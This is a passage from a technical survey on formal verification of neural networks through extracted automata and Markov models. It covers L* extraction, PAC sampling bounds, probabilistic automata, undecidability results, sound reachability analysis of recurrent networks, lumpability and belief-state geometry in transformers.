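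One of those ten was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Another network, trained on a language of simple email addresses, had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the method soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Finding such errors is an advantage for verification, since the smallest automata of Omlin and Giles left out most of their networks' errors. But L* also tries to reproduce the errors. On the email network, it ran out of time with a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was nearly random.

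### Guarantees from sampling

Random sampling finds fewer counterexamples but permits a statistical guarantee. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, presented an algorithm that extracts an approximately correct automaton, and Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the theory. The analyst chooses a distribution D over strings, an error bound ε and a risk δ. At the i-th equivalence query, the algorithm draws

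mᵢ = (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)

strings from D and accepts the automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. An automaton with an error above ε passes with probability below (1 − ε)^mᵢ, which is less than e^(−εmᵢ) = δ/2ⁱ. Over all queries these probabilities add up to less than δ. This is a PAC guarantee: with confidence at least 1 − δ, an accepted automaton disagrees with the network on a string from D with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first query needs about 5,300 strings.

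L* may never finish on a network, because networks can recognize languages that no finite automaton can. Mayr and colleagues therefore use Bounded-L*, which stops at a maximum number of states. If the last automaton still disagrees with the network on k sampled strings, the error bound is weaker. In the example, five disagreements raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.8%.

The guarantee depends heavily on D. Suppose a network recognizes balanced parentheses perfectly, and D is uniform over strings of 20 parentheses. Only 16,796 of the 1,048,576 possible strings are balanced, so an automaton that rejects everything has an error of 1.6% and satisfies the guarantee for ε = 0.02. The guarantee also does not bound the error on strings chosen by an attacker, or on long strings if D includes only short ones.

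Even a small error in an extracted automaton can cause a model checker to report violations that are absent from the network. Mayr and colleagues trained a network to recognize normal runs of a cruise controller and checked whether braking occurs only after acceleration, with no other braking in between. Several of the automata they extracted violated this property, but the network rejected every violating sequence that the model checker returned. They then sampled two million sequences for each of these automata and found no violating sequence that both the automaton and the network accepted.

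Their alternative applies L* directly to the violations, the strings that the network accepts and the property forbids. If the learned automaton is nonempty, at least one membership query must have found a real violation. If it is empty, a string from D is a violation with probability at most ε, at the same confidence. For the cruise controller, every run returned an empty automaton, in under a second on average, while extracting the network's own automaton took minutes or timed out. An empty automaton provides little more evidence than a random test that found no violations. The automaton was more useful for a shopping site, where the researchers had planted faulty sequences in the training data. The method found that the network accepted purchases with an empty cart, and the automaton helped to show when this happened.

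### Automata with probabilities

In each state, a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) assigns a probability to every possible next symbol and to stopping, and each symbol leads to exactly one next state. Sampling symbols from these probabilities makes the sequence of states a DTMC, which a model checker can analyze.

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) adapted L* to extract PDFAs from networks that predict the next symbol. Each cell of their observation table holds the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it. The probability of the whole string would not work because it is close to zero for almost any long string, so long strings would look alike.

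A network rarely produces exactly the same distribution twice, so the algorithm treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.38 matches both 0.30 and 0.46, but 0.30 does not match 0.46. The algorithm therefore groups the rows and keeps splitting groups until all members of a group match and each symbol leads from one group to only one other. The algorithm stops when an equivalence query, which compared at most 500 samples in these experiments, finds no difference larger than t. If it runs out of time first, it returns an automaton that is within t of the network on every prefix in the table.

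Two states that agree within t at each step can differ by much more than t over a run. With t = 0.1, the algorithm can merge a state that has no risk of failure with one that has a 10% risk per step. Over 20 steps, the second state fails with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The choice of t also affects the number of states. On one language, the algorithm found a single state with t = 0.1, and that state's most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 37.6% of cases. With t = 0.05 and no cutoff for unlikely strings, it found 152 states, and the disagreement rate fell to 9.3%.

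The same error rate appears below for four of the languages. SPiCe is a sequence-prediction challenge, and UHL 1 is an artificial language that cycles through nine states.

| Language | PDFA from queries | Spectral method | Fixed window | Merging of sampled strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPiCe 2 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% | 41.9% |
| SPiCe 4 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% | 63.9% |
| SPiCe 14 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% | 64.1% |
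| UHL 1 | 0% | 0% | 12.9% | 0.4% |

The fixed-window model is a Markov chain whose state is at most the last five symbols. It cannot track a cycle of unlimited length, and it lost on all three artificial languages designed to require this. But it won clearly on six of the ten SPiCe languages, including SPiCe 4 and 14, where the query method hit its limit of 5,000 prefixes. Recent symbols were evidently enough to predict these networks fairly well, and the fixed-window model was trained on five million samples.

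The spectral method produces a weighted automaton, in which a string can follow several paths. The string's weight is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. Stéphane Ayache and colleagues (2018) applied this method to recurrent networks. The method fills a table of prefixes and suffixes with numbers from the network, then uses singular value decomposition, which approximates a matrix by a simpler one, to find an automaton with a chosen number of states. Takamasa Okudono and colleagues (2019) kept the equivalence queries and answered them by regression on the network's hidden states. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) note in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the regression method came without theoretical guarantees. Weighted automata are more flexible than PDFAs, but their weights need not be probabilities,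 so tools for Markov chains may not work on them.

### What no algorithm can decide

Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can decide, for every PDFA and recurrent language model, whether the two are equivalent. Their networks have one hidden layer, rational weights, unlimited precision and ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights such a network assigns to finite strings need not sum to 1.

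The proof relies on these networks being able to simulate any computer program. One neuron stays at zero until the program halts. Until then, the network behaves like a one-state automaton that stops with probability 1/2 at each step, and afterwards it does not. An algorithm for deciding equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either. For the same class of networks, no algorithm can decide whether any string accepted by a given DFA has a weight above a given threshold. A safety analyst would want to answer this question if the DFA describes unsafe outputs.

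Equivalence becomes decidable when the strings are limited to length m, but it is EXP-hard. The worst cases take time exponential in the size of the problem, measured with m written in binary.

Marzouk and de la Higuera then considered consistent networks, whose string probabilities do sum to 1, with any computable activation function. An algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs by more than c between such a network and a consistent probabilistic automaton. It checks strings until those checked have a total probability of at least 1 − c in both models, after which no remaining string's probability can differ by more than c. This measure is weak for long texts because if every string has a probability below c in both models, the algorithm finds no difference above c, even if the models' most likely strings are entirely different.

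With a length limit, this problem is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm solves every case. The result also applies to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision, which the undecidability proof does not cover. However, the network in the NP-hardness proof has only two neurons and ignores its input. The difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, which can move to several states on the same symbol. The proof therefore does not settle whether comparison with a PDFA is equally hard.

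### Transformers and language models

A transformer that classifies strings, such as BERT, reads the whole string at once and carries no state from one symbol to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first trained a small recurrent network to imitate the transformer. They trained it to match the transformer's classifications and to produce a final hidden vector similar to the one the transformer classifies from. They then used the 2017 method of Weiss and colleagues to extract an automaton from the recurrent network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the state transitions are a "simulation" and do not show how the transformer processes a string.

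| Language | Transformer correct | Recurrent network agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomita 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Binary multiples of 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The method works well where the transformer learned the language. The parity result is suspicious because the automaton agrees almost perfectly with the transformer (99.6%), while the recurrent network it came from does not. Perhaps the transformer and the automaton both give nearly every string the same label, in which case their high agreement means little.

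For languages that the transformer failed to learn, the automata had around 30 states, although the correct ones have fewer than 10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorization of particular sequences. The extra states could also come from the recurrent network, which agrees with the transformer only 65% to 78% of the time on Tomita 5 and the multiples of 3.

A PDFA can be learned from a text-generating model's next-token probabilities alone, so no stand-in is needed. The main obstacle is the size of the vocabulary. L* needs a row for every one-symbol extension of every state, so 1,000 states and 100,000 tokens require 100 million rows. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* by restricting GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to a few permitted continuations at each step. Their algorithm skips strings with zero probability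 under the restriction, which made it about 24 times faster than the standard version on random automata with 1,000 states.

In one experiment, GPT-2 completed "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, and only the two most likely fields for each prompt were kept. When the field's name included the space before it, engineering was in the top two only for the man. Without the space, the tokenizer split some names into different tokens, and engineering was in the top two only for the woman. An automaton learned from one of these versions could not support a general conclusion about bias.

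Carrasco and colleagues also generated 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 from GPT-2 and from a learned PDFA. When they allowed only single digits, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets. When they allowed all 994 numeric tokens, a coarse test still found no significant difference, but finer tests found very strong differences. The PDFA captured the first digit well but the later digits less accurately.

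*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata from networks with very large or infinite alphabets, using recorded traces instead of queries. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) combines automata learning with abstraction guided by a language model to discover the strategies of AI agents.

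## Estimated transition probabilities and sound bounds

After choosing the abstract states, an analyst has to decide which transitions between them to include and how likely each one is. The usual method is to count transitions in recorded runs, as Du and colleagues did for DeepSpeech. Counting works on any system that can be run, but it gives no reliable information about transitions that don't appear in those runs. The alternative is to use the network's weights to prove which transitions are possible, or to prove bounds on their probabilities. A proof also covers unrecorded runs, but researchers have verified only small recurrent networks this way.

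### Frequency estimates and smoothing

Let nᵢⱼ be the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, and nᵢ the number of recorded moves out of i. The frequency estimator is

âᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

ProbGuard's probability for turning on the stove, 31/184 or about 0.17, is an estimate of this kind. If the 184 moves were independent draws, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.12 to 0.23.

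The estimator gives probability zero to every move missing from the traces. This is a problem in safety work, where the moves of interest are rare, because deleting one arrow can change the probability of reaching a state from 1 to 0. Suppose 30 independent runs all end without an unsafe event. If the true rate is p per run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.095. The estimated rate is therefore zero, but its 95% upper confidence bound is about 9.5%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 runs without an unsafe event, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

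Laplace smoothing avoids the zeros by adding a small constant α to the count of every possible move. If state i has kᵢ possible successors, then

âᵢⱼ = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

for each of them, and zero for the rest. Take a state with three possible successors and 30 recorded departures, none of them to the unsafe state. With α = 1 the estimated risk per step is 1/33, or 3%, and with α = 0.1 it is 0.3%. So the model no longer treats the unseen move as impossible, but the number it attaches to that move comes mostly from α.

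Someone also has to specify which transitions are possible. In ProbGuard, domain experts rule out those that make no sense, such as one from "collision" to "reached destination", and the smoothing applies only to the rest.

### From single transitions to whole properties

Small errors in the transition probabilities can produce large errors in results computed from them. Suppose that at each step a process fails with probability 0.001, succeeds with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability of eventual failure is 0.5. If the analyst estimates 0.0005 for failure and 0.0015 for success, each estimate is off by 0.0005, but the computed probability of eventual failure is 0.25.

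If every run begins in the same state and stops when it either returns there or fails, the errors cancel in the frequency chain's probability of failing before returning. That probability is exactly the share of recorded runs that failed. In an example with ten runs, eight go from the start to X and back, while the other two spend three steps in X and then fail. The traces contain 14 departures from X: eight to the start, four to X itself and two to failure. In the frequency chain, the probability f of failing from X satisfies f = 2/14 + (4/14)f, which gives f = 0.2, matching the two failures in ten runs.

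The two figures agree because runs enter each intermediate state exactly as often as they leave it, so the chain reproduces the average flows in the data. This holds even without the Markov property. The ten runs above lack that property, since failure came only after three steps in X, but the chain gives a 14% chance of failing straight after the first. It therefore gets the timing of failure wrong, much as the merged tool-call chain had the right mean stay but the wrong tail.

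For this time-to-failure property, the analyst needs no more runs than ordinary simulation does. The estimate is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, once the number of runs n satisfies

n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) [1/4 − (|1/2 − p̂| − 2ε/3)²]

where p̂ is the share of runs that failed. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 18,400 runs if half of them fail and 1,900 if 2% do. Fitting a chain is free in this sense, though for this one question it also adds nothing to the plain count.

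### One bound for many properties

Analysts often don't know in advance which properties they will need to check. With smoothing, a single PAC guarantee can cover every property in computation tree logic (CTL), which resembles PCTL but uses "every continuation" and "some continuation" instead of probabilities. The guarantee applies to the probability that a run satisfies such a property, for example that it eventually becomes unsafe. No uniform bound is possible for full PCTL. If a state's true risk is exactly 0.1, an arbitrarily small estimation error can change whether the state satisfies "the risk is at most 0.1", and can therefore change the result for any larger formula containing that condition.

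To get the guarantee for all of CTL, the analyst needs the list of possible moves and enough recorded departures from every state i:

nᵢ ≥ (1.1 B)² H

H is the number of observations that the earlier formula requires for the least certain transition out of the state, with δ divided by the number of states that have more than one successor. B describes how slowly runs leave the undecided states. For a given target, a state is undecided if a run from it may reach the target but is not certain to. The chain's conditioning for that target is the lowest probability, over all undecided starting states, of leaving the undecided states within ℓ steps. B is the largest value of ℓ divided by the conditioning, over all targets.

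A chain that stays longer in undecided states needs far more data, because a small error in the probabilities has an effect at every extra step. In the example with success and failure at 0.001 each, the process leaves the undecided state with probability 0.002 per step, so B is 500. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 14 million recorded steps. Estimating the failure probability by direct simulation takes about 180 runs averaging 500 steps each, or about 90,000 steps. Part of this gap arises because the bound is loose. For the estimates given above, the underlying inequality limits the error to 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25.

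Rare states increase the amount of data needed. CTL can express properties of what happens after all nine components of a machine have failed, so the traces must contain that state many times even if it almost never occurs. Estimating only the probability of reaching that state doesn't require so many visits to it.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes patterns along a single run, and no finite number of traces gives a uniform error bound over all LTL formulas. For example, suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.5 and the fitted chance is 0.501. Over 16 million tosses, the share of heads exceeds 0.5005 with a probability of about 0.003% for the true coin and 99.997% for the fitted one. An LTL formula can express this event by listing every sequence with that many heads, although it would be extremely long. More data would bring the fitted chance closer to 0.5, but a longer formula would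 again have very different probabilities under the two coins.

The guarantees so far assume that the analyst can restart the system at will. In *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) found how long a single run is necessary and sufficient without restarts, up to logarithmic factors. The length depends on how often the chain visits its rarest state and on its spectral gap, which measures how quickly it forgets where it started. An agent that rarely leaves one mode of behavior has a small gap, so a long trace of it contains less information than its length suggests.

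### Bounds that assume the Markov property

Except for the bookkeeping identity, all these results assume that the traces come from a Markov chain on the chosen states. They bound the error from having too few traces, but not the error from grouping the wrong things into one state.

In the tool-call example, a process that has just entered the merged state X leaves it with probability 0.9, but more data would only bring the estimated probability of leaving X closer to 0.5. ProbGuard applies this type of PAC analysis to agents, under the same assumption about its predicates.

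The continuous hidden vectors follow a Markov chain when the network generates its own input, but working with them directly does not help either. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) extends a recent result by Karagulyan and Alquier to continuous chains. Their bound, which an analyst can compute from the sample alone, limits the error of a classifier trained on Markov data but does not certify a transition matrix between clusters.

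### Sound successor sets and probability intervals

A sound over-approximation is a finite model proved to include every behavior of the concrete system, and possibly others. To build one, the analyst draws an arrow from one region to another whenever at least one concrete state in the first can move into the second.

A network might have a single hidden number h, which becomes max(0, 0.8h + x − 0.1) when the network reads an input x between 0 and 0.2. If h starts between 0.3 and 0.4, its next value lies between 0.14 and 0.42. With cells of width 0.1, the sound model therefore needs arrows from the starting cell to four cells, but recorded runs might contain moves to only two of them. Omlin and Giles followed only the first vector to arrive in each cell, so they would have drawn one arrow per input symbol.

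With many neurons, the exact set of next values has a complicated shape, so a verifier usually encloses it in a simpler one. The enclosure may touch cells that the network never reaches, which adds false arrows to the model. These arrows can cause false alarms, but if the model never reaches an unsafe cell, the network never reaches one either.

Successor sets don't include probabilities. When the environment is random in a known way, the analyst can give each arrow an interval that contains the move's probability from every concrete state in the region. The result is an interval Markov model. The model checker computes the best and worst outcomes over all ways of choosing probabilities at each step that lie within the intervals and sum to 1.

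The probability of leaving the merged state X at each step is between 0.1 and 0.9. The process was required to return to C within 20 steps of entering X, with probability at least 0.99. In the worst case, it stays in X with probability 0.9 at every step, so the probability of returning in time is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. The true probability is 0.9865, which is below the required 0.99, but the fitted chain gave 0.999999. The interval model correctly does not certify the requirement, although its lower bound is loose because a real process never enters X through the retry cycle.

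Analysts can also put confidence intervals calculated from transition counts into such a model. A model checker treats these statistical intervals and sound intervals identically, but they mean different things. With enough data, the statistical interval for leaving X shrinks towards 0.5, while the sound interval stays at 0.1 to 0.9 because the two concrete states differ.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Gross and Spieker, describes how Bacci and Parker (2022) built interval MDPs for stochastic neural policies. Bacci and Parker enclosed groups of states in polyhedra with fixed face directions, used integer programming to bound the policy's action probabilities, and refined the regions where the bounds were too wide. Gross and Spieker say such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. Their own method queries the policy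 in each reachable state, so network size has little effect on how well it scales. It requires discrete states and a memoryless policy, which excludes recurrent networks.

### Predicate abstraction with probabilities

In *Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories* (2007), Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns made predicate abstraction practical for programs with random steps. Predicate abstraction groups together states that satisfy the same conditions. Their tool, PASS, uses an automatic theorem prover to find every transition between groups that corresponds to a transition in the original program.

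One example is a loop with a counter i that starts at 0 and a limit N, any whole number above 2. At each step, i goes up by one with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it stays the same, and the program enters a bad state if i equals N − 1. The predicates are "i < N − 1", "i = N − 1" and "bad". These predicates reduce infinitely many programs, one for each N, to four reachable abstract states.

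While i is below N − 1, the abstract state does not record how far the counter still has to go. If the counter is at least two short of N − 1, the next step always keeps it below N − 1. If it is one short, it reaches N − 1 with probability 0.9. A frequency estimate would average the two cases, and the result would depend on N. PASS keeps both as alternatives, as in an MDP, and the model checker uses the worse one. The bad state can be reached only from i = N − 1, with probability 0.1, so the upper bound is 0.1 for every N, which here is also the exact probability.

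The method proves only upper bounds. If the abstract model has a 30% chance of reaching a bad state, the program's chance may be anywhere from zero to 30%, and the analyst must refine the predicates to find out.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extended the approach to neural policies in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2025). For each candidate move, a constraint solver looks for a concrete state in the region where the policy chooses the corresponding action. This excludes moves that the environment allows but the policy never makes. The algorithm starts with one predicate, "unsafe". Whenever the risk in the abstract model exceeds the permitted level, the algorithm checks whether the runs responsible exist in the concrete system. If they do not, it adds predicates that rule them out.

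They tested the algorithm on versions of three planning problems with random events, such as a truck that may drop a package. The policies were feed-forward networks, which have no memory, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The algorithm completed 16 of 32 cases within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For a policy that stacks four blocks and has layers of 64 neurons, it placed the probability of an unsafe state between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. In ten of the unfinished cases, the bounds were still 0.1 and 1, which is hardly informative. One general-purpose probabilistic model checker solved a single case, and the others solved none.

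### Sound verification of recurrent networks

Recurrent networks are harder to verify than feed-forward networks because errors in an enclosure feed back into the next step. The oldest general method is unrolling, which copies the network once per time step and connects the copies into one large feed-forward network that a standard verifier can handle. The tool RNSVerify uses this method. Since verification time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, unrolling suits only small networks and short sequences.

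In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) avoid copying the network for each time step by proving a bound on its memory that holds at every step. Their small example has one memory unit, which updates to max(0, old value + input), with inputs between −3 and 3. They want to prove that the output, which equals the new value, stays below 16 for five steps. They propose that the value stored before step t is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at step 1, when the memory is zero. If it holds at step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. The output at step 5 is therefore at most 15.

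The tool uses such an invariant by replacing each memory unit with an ordinary input restricted to the proved range, and adding one input for time. The resulting network is barely larger than the original, however long the sequence. It allows combinations of memory values that never occur together in the original, so a failed proof doesn't show that the original violates the property. The tool searches for suitable slopes automatically, but each unit's limit can depend on the others, so tightening one may invalidate another.

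Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each. Each network has one or two recurrent layers with two, four or eight memory units, followed by five ordinary layers, so most of its neurons have no memory. They checked whether changing every input value by up to 0.01 could make the runner-up speaker overtake the network's choice after 2 to 20 steps. The tool proved that it could not in 1,919 of 2,850 cases, with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and left the other 931 undecided. Longer sequences were harder to certify because the proved range of values widens steadily with time, while the actual range usually does not. On a smaller network, the tool verified a 180-step sequence in 2.5 seconds, whereas RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

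Other methods track the set of reachable hidden vectors from step to step. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues) uses polyhedra for networks that model decision-making in neuroscience. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes each set as a star, which is a center plus combinations of basis vectors, with linear constraints on the coefficients. Multiplying a star by a matrix gives another star. A ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs, complicates the calculation when its input can have either sign, because the star then splits in two.

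In the worst case, a network with n hidden neurons and p outputs produces 2^(Tn+p) stars by step T. For ten hidden neurons, two outputs and five steps, that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Tran and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate method, which avoids splitting but gives a larger enclosure. They report that their exact method is ten times faster than earlier tools and the approximate one 100 to 5,000 times faster. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies star sets to LSTMs.

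Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the analyst balance precision against computation. Their sets use one binary variable for each ReLU neuron whose input can have either sign, and the analyst sets a maximum number of these variables. The method assigns them to the neurons where approximation would be least accurate, and encloses the input-output pairs of each remaining neuron in a triangle. For an input range of −1 to 1, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. Raising the maximum never enlarges the computed set, and with enough variables the set is exact.

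The method can also work backwards from an unsafe region to find all the starting points that lead there. Zhang and Xu illustrate the trade-off with a recurrent network of ten hidden neurons at step 5. They assume that a recurrent network also represents the physical system under control, so the proof applies to the real machine only as far as that network describes it correctly.

These methods generally fix the number of steps in advance. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) presented the first sound algorithm for verifying a recurrent agent in its environment without limiting the number of steps.

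The recurrent layers in the examples above have at most ten neurons each, while DeepSpeech's hidden state has 2,048 coordinates. Counting transitions still works for a network of that size, but the Markov model of DeepSpeech came without an error bound.

| | Estimation from traces | Sound abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs | Recorded runs and, for smoothing, a list of possible moves | The network's weights and a mathematical description of its inputs or environment |
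| Assumes | The abstract states form a Markov chain, except for the time-to-failure property | The description covers everything the network will meet |
| Guarantees | An error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, for time to failure or all of CTL | Upper limits or ranges that hold for every run of the described system |
| Moves absent from the traces | Probability zero, or a value that depends on α | Included if possible |
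| When it goes wrong | A precise but false probability | A range too wide to use, or no answer in time |
| Reach | Any system that can be run, including a speech recognizer with 2,048 hidden coordinates, though often with too little data for the guarantee | Recurrent networks of about 220 neurons, few of them with memory, over 2 to 20 steps; 180 steps on a smaller one; policies without memory with two layers of up to 64 neurons |

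## Testing whether the abstract states are Markov

The guarantees for estimated chains hold only if the abstract states are Markov. Usually they are not, even when the network's full hidden vector follows a Markov chain. Two hidden vectors grouped into the same abstract state can have different futures, and the earlier abstract states carry information about which vector is present, so knowing them improves the prediction of the next state.

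*Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) says that merging the states of a Markov chain typically produces a process that is not Markov. According to *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012), Gurvits and Ledoux showed that lumpable chains, which stay Markov after merging, are nowhere dense among all Markov chains. So even if a chain is lumpable, an arbitrarily small change to its transition probabilities can make it non-lumpable.

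### Eight states in four pairs

*Markov state models revisited* (Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman, 2026), a paper on simulating molecules, uses an example small enough to solve by hand. A process moves along a row of eight states. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays put, each with probability 1/3, except that at either end it stays put with probability 2/3. The paper groups adjacent states into four pairs. A Markov chain fitted to a very long trace of these pairs gives each move to a neighboring pair a probability of 1/6.

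The fitted chain correctly predicts that the process spends a quarter of its time in each pair, but it underestimates how long the process takes to cross the row. When the process enters the second pair from the first, it is in state 3 and cannot reach the third pair on its next step. The fitted chain gives that move a probability of 1/6. After entering the first pair, the process takes 60 steps on average to reach the last one, while the fitted chain predicts 36.

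An observer who sees only the pairs can predict better by tracking a belief state, which is the probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. When the process enters the first pair, it must be in state 2, and it leaves on the next step with probability 1/3. If it stays, states 1 and 2 are equally likely, and the probability of leaving falls to 1/6. After another step in the pair, the probability is 2/15, and after one more it is 5/39. It keeps changing for as long as the process stays, approaching 0.127 without reaching it. A perfect predictor of the four pairs therefore needs infinitely many belief states, even though the process has only eight states.

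### Belief states in transformers

The same calculation works for any HMM. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the probability that the process, starting from hidden state i, emits symbol x and moves to state j. If the current belief is the row vector η and the observer sees x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x. The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new symbol, so the beliefs form a Markov chain even when the symbols do not.

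David Blackwell introduced these distributions to calculate the entropy of functions of Markov chains, according to *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020). A grouped chain is such a function, and *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) notes that it generally corresponds to an HMM. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) found that optimal prediction of an HMM's output generically requires uncountably many belief states. In that case, any finite partition must put different beliefs into the same cell.

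This matters for neural networks because training on next-token prediction seems to produce belief states inside them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from an HMM with three hidden states. The beliefs for this HMM, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. They then fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artifact of the fitting.

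Their other HMM repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer who knows where the cycle starts must remember the first bit to predict the third. Many of this HMM's 36 belief states likewise give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits. The transformer represented these states differently, and distances between its representations followed distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The full arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers. An analyst who groups activations by their next-token distribution, or who clusters a single layer, could therefore merge states that give different predictions two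 steps ahead.

These HMMs had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six pretrained open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They prompted each model with 20,000 symbols from an HMM, for 40 HMMs in all. Linear maps recovered the beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief component of the activations with that of a different history shifted the model's predictions towards those appropriate to that history. They had selected HMMs with low entropy and distinctive belief geometry, so the result may not hold for others. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a Markov chain that remembers three to five symbols, although its activations contained more information than that. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking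 Text* (2026) trained a language model on text with a hidden eight-state variable and found a noisy version of the ideal observer's beliefs.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

Beliefs can vary continuously and still cluster in a few regions that behave almost like states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on transformers trained on HMMs, where the correct states and transition probabilities are known. The HMMs all had four hidden states, six symbols and the same transition matrix, and differed only in their symbol probabilities. In the easy version, three states each emitted a characteristic symbol 72% to 78% of the time. In the hard version, no state emitted any symbol more than 25% of the time.

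Abdullah X trained 15 two-layer transformers, using five random seeds at each level, and stopped each one when its validation loss came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible. (A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm.) He then grouped the activations into four clusters with k-means, matched the clusters to the hidden states using labeled calibration sequences, and counted the transitions between clusters on held-out sequences. The error is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between corresponding rows of the true and recovered transition matrices, which is zero if the matrices are identical.

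| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Last four symbols, clustered directly | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |

In the easy case, the trained transformer beat one with random weights by only about 0.006, which is well within the variation between seeds. The latest symbol is a good clue to the hidden state in this case, and random weights already send different recent symbols to different regions. The recovered matrix therefore reflects the data and the architecture, not what the network learned. A comparison with shuffled labels alone would have made the result look like strong evidence that training had created four internal states. Only the medium case shows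 an effect of training, which reduced the error for every seed, by 0.049 on average.

The belief test had the same problem. A linear map recovered the beliefs from the trained activations with an R² of 0.925 in the easy case, but it worked about as well on the untrained network, and a map from the last four symbols did at least as well. Shai and colleagues have better evidence of learning, because their fractal emerged gradually during training.

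Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already explained why untrained recurrent networks form meaningful clusters. When the weights are small and random, reading the same symbol from any two hidden vectors multiplies the distance between them by at most some factor C below 1. After the same r symbols, the two vectors are at most Cʳ times the width of the hidden space apart, whatever came before. Clusters therefore group histories that end in the same symbols, much like the states of a Markov chain with a variable-length memory.

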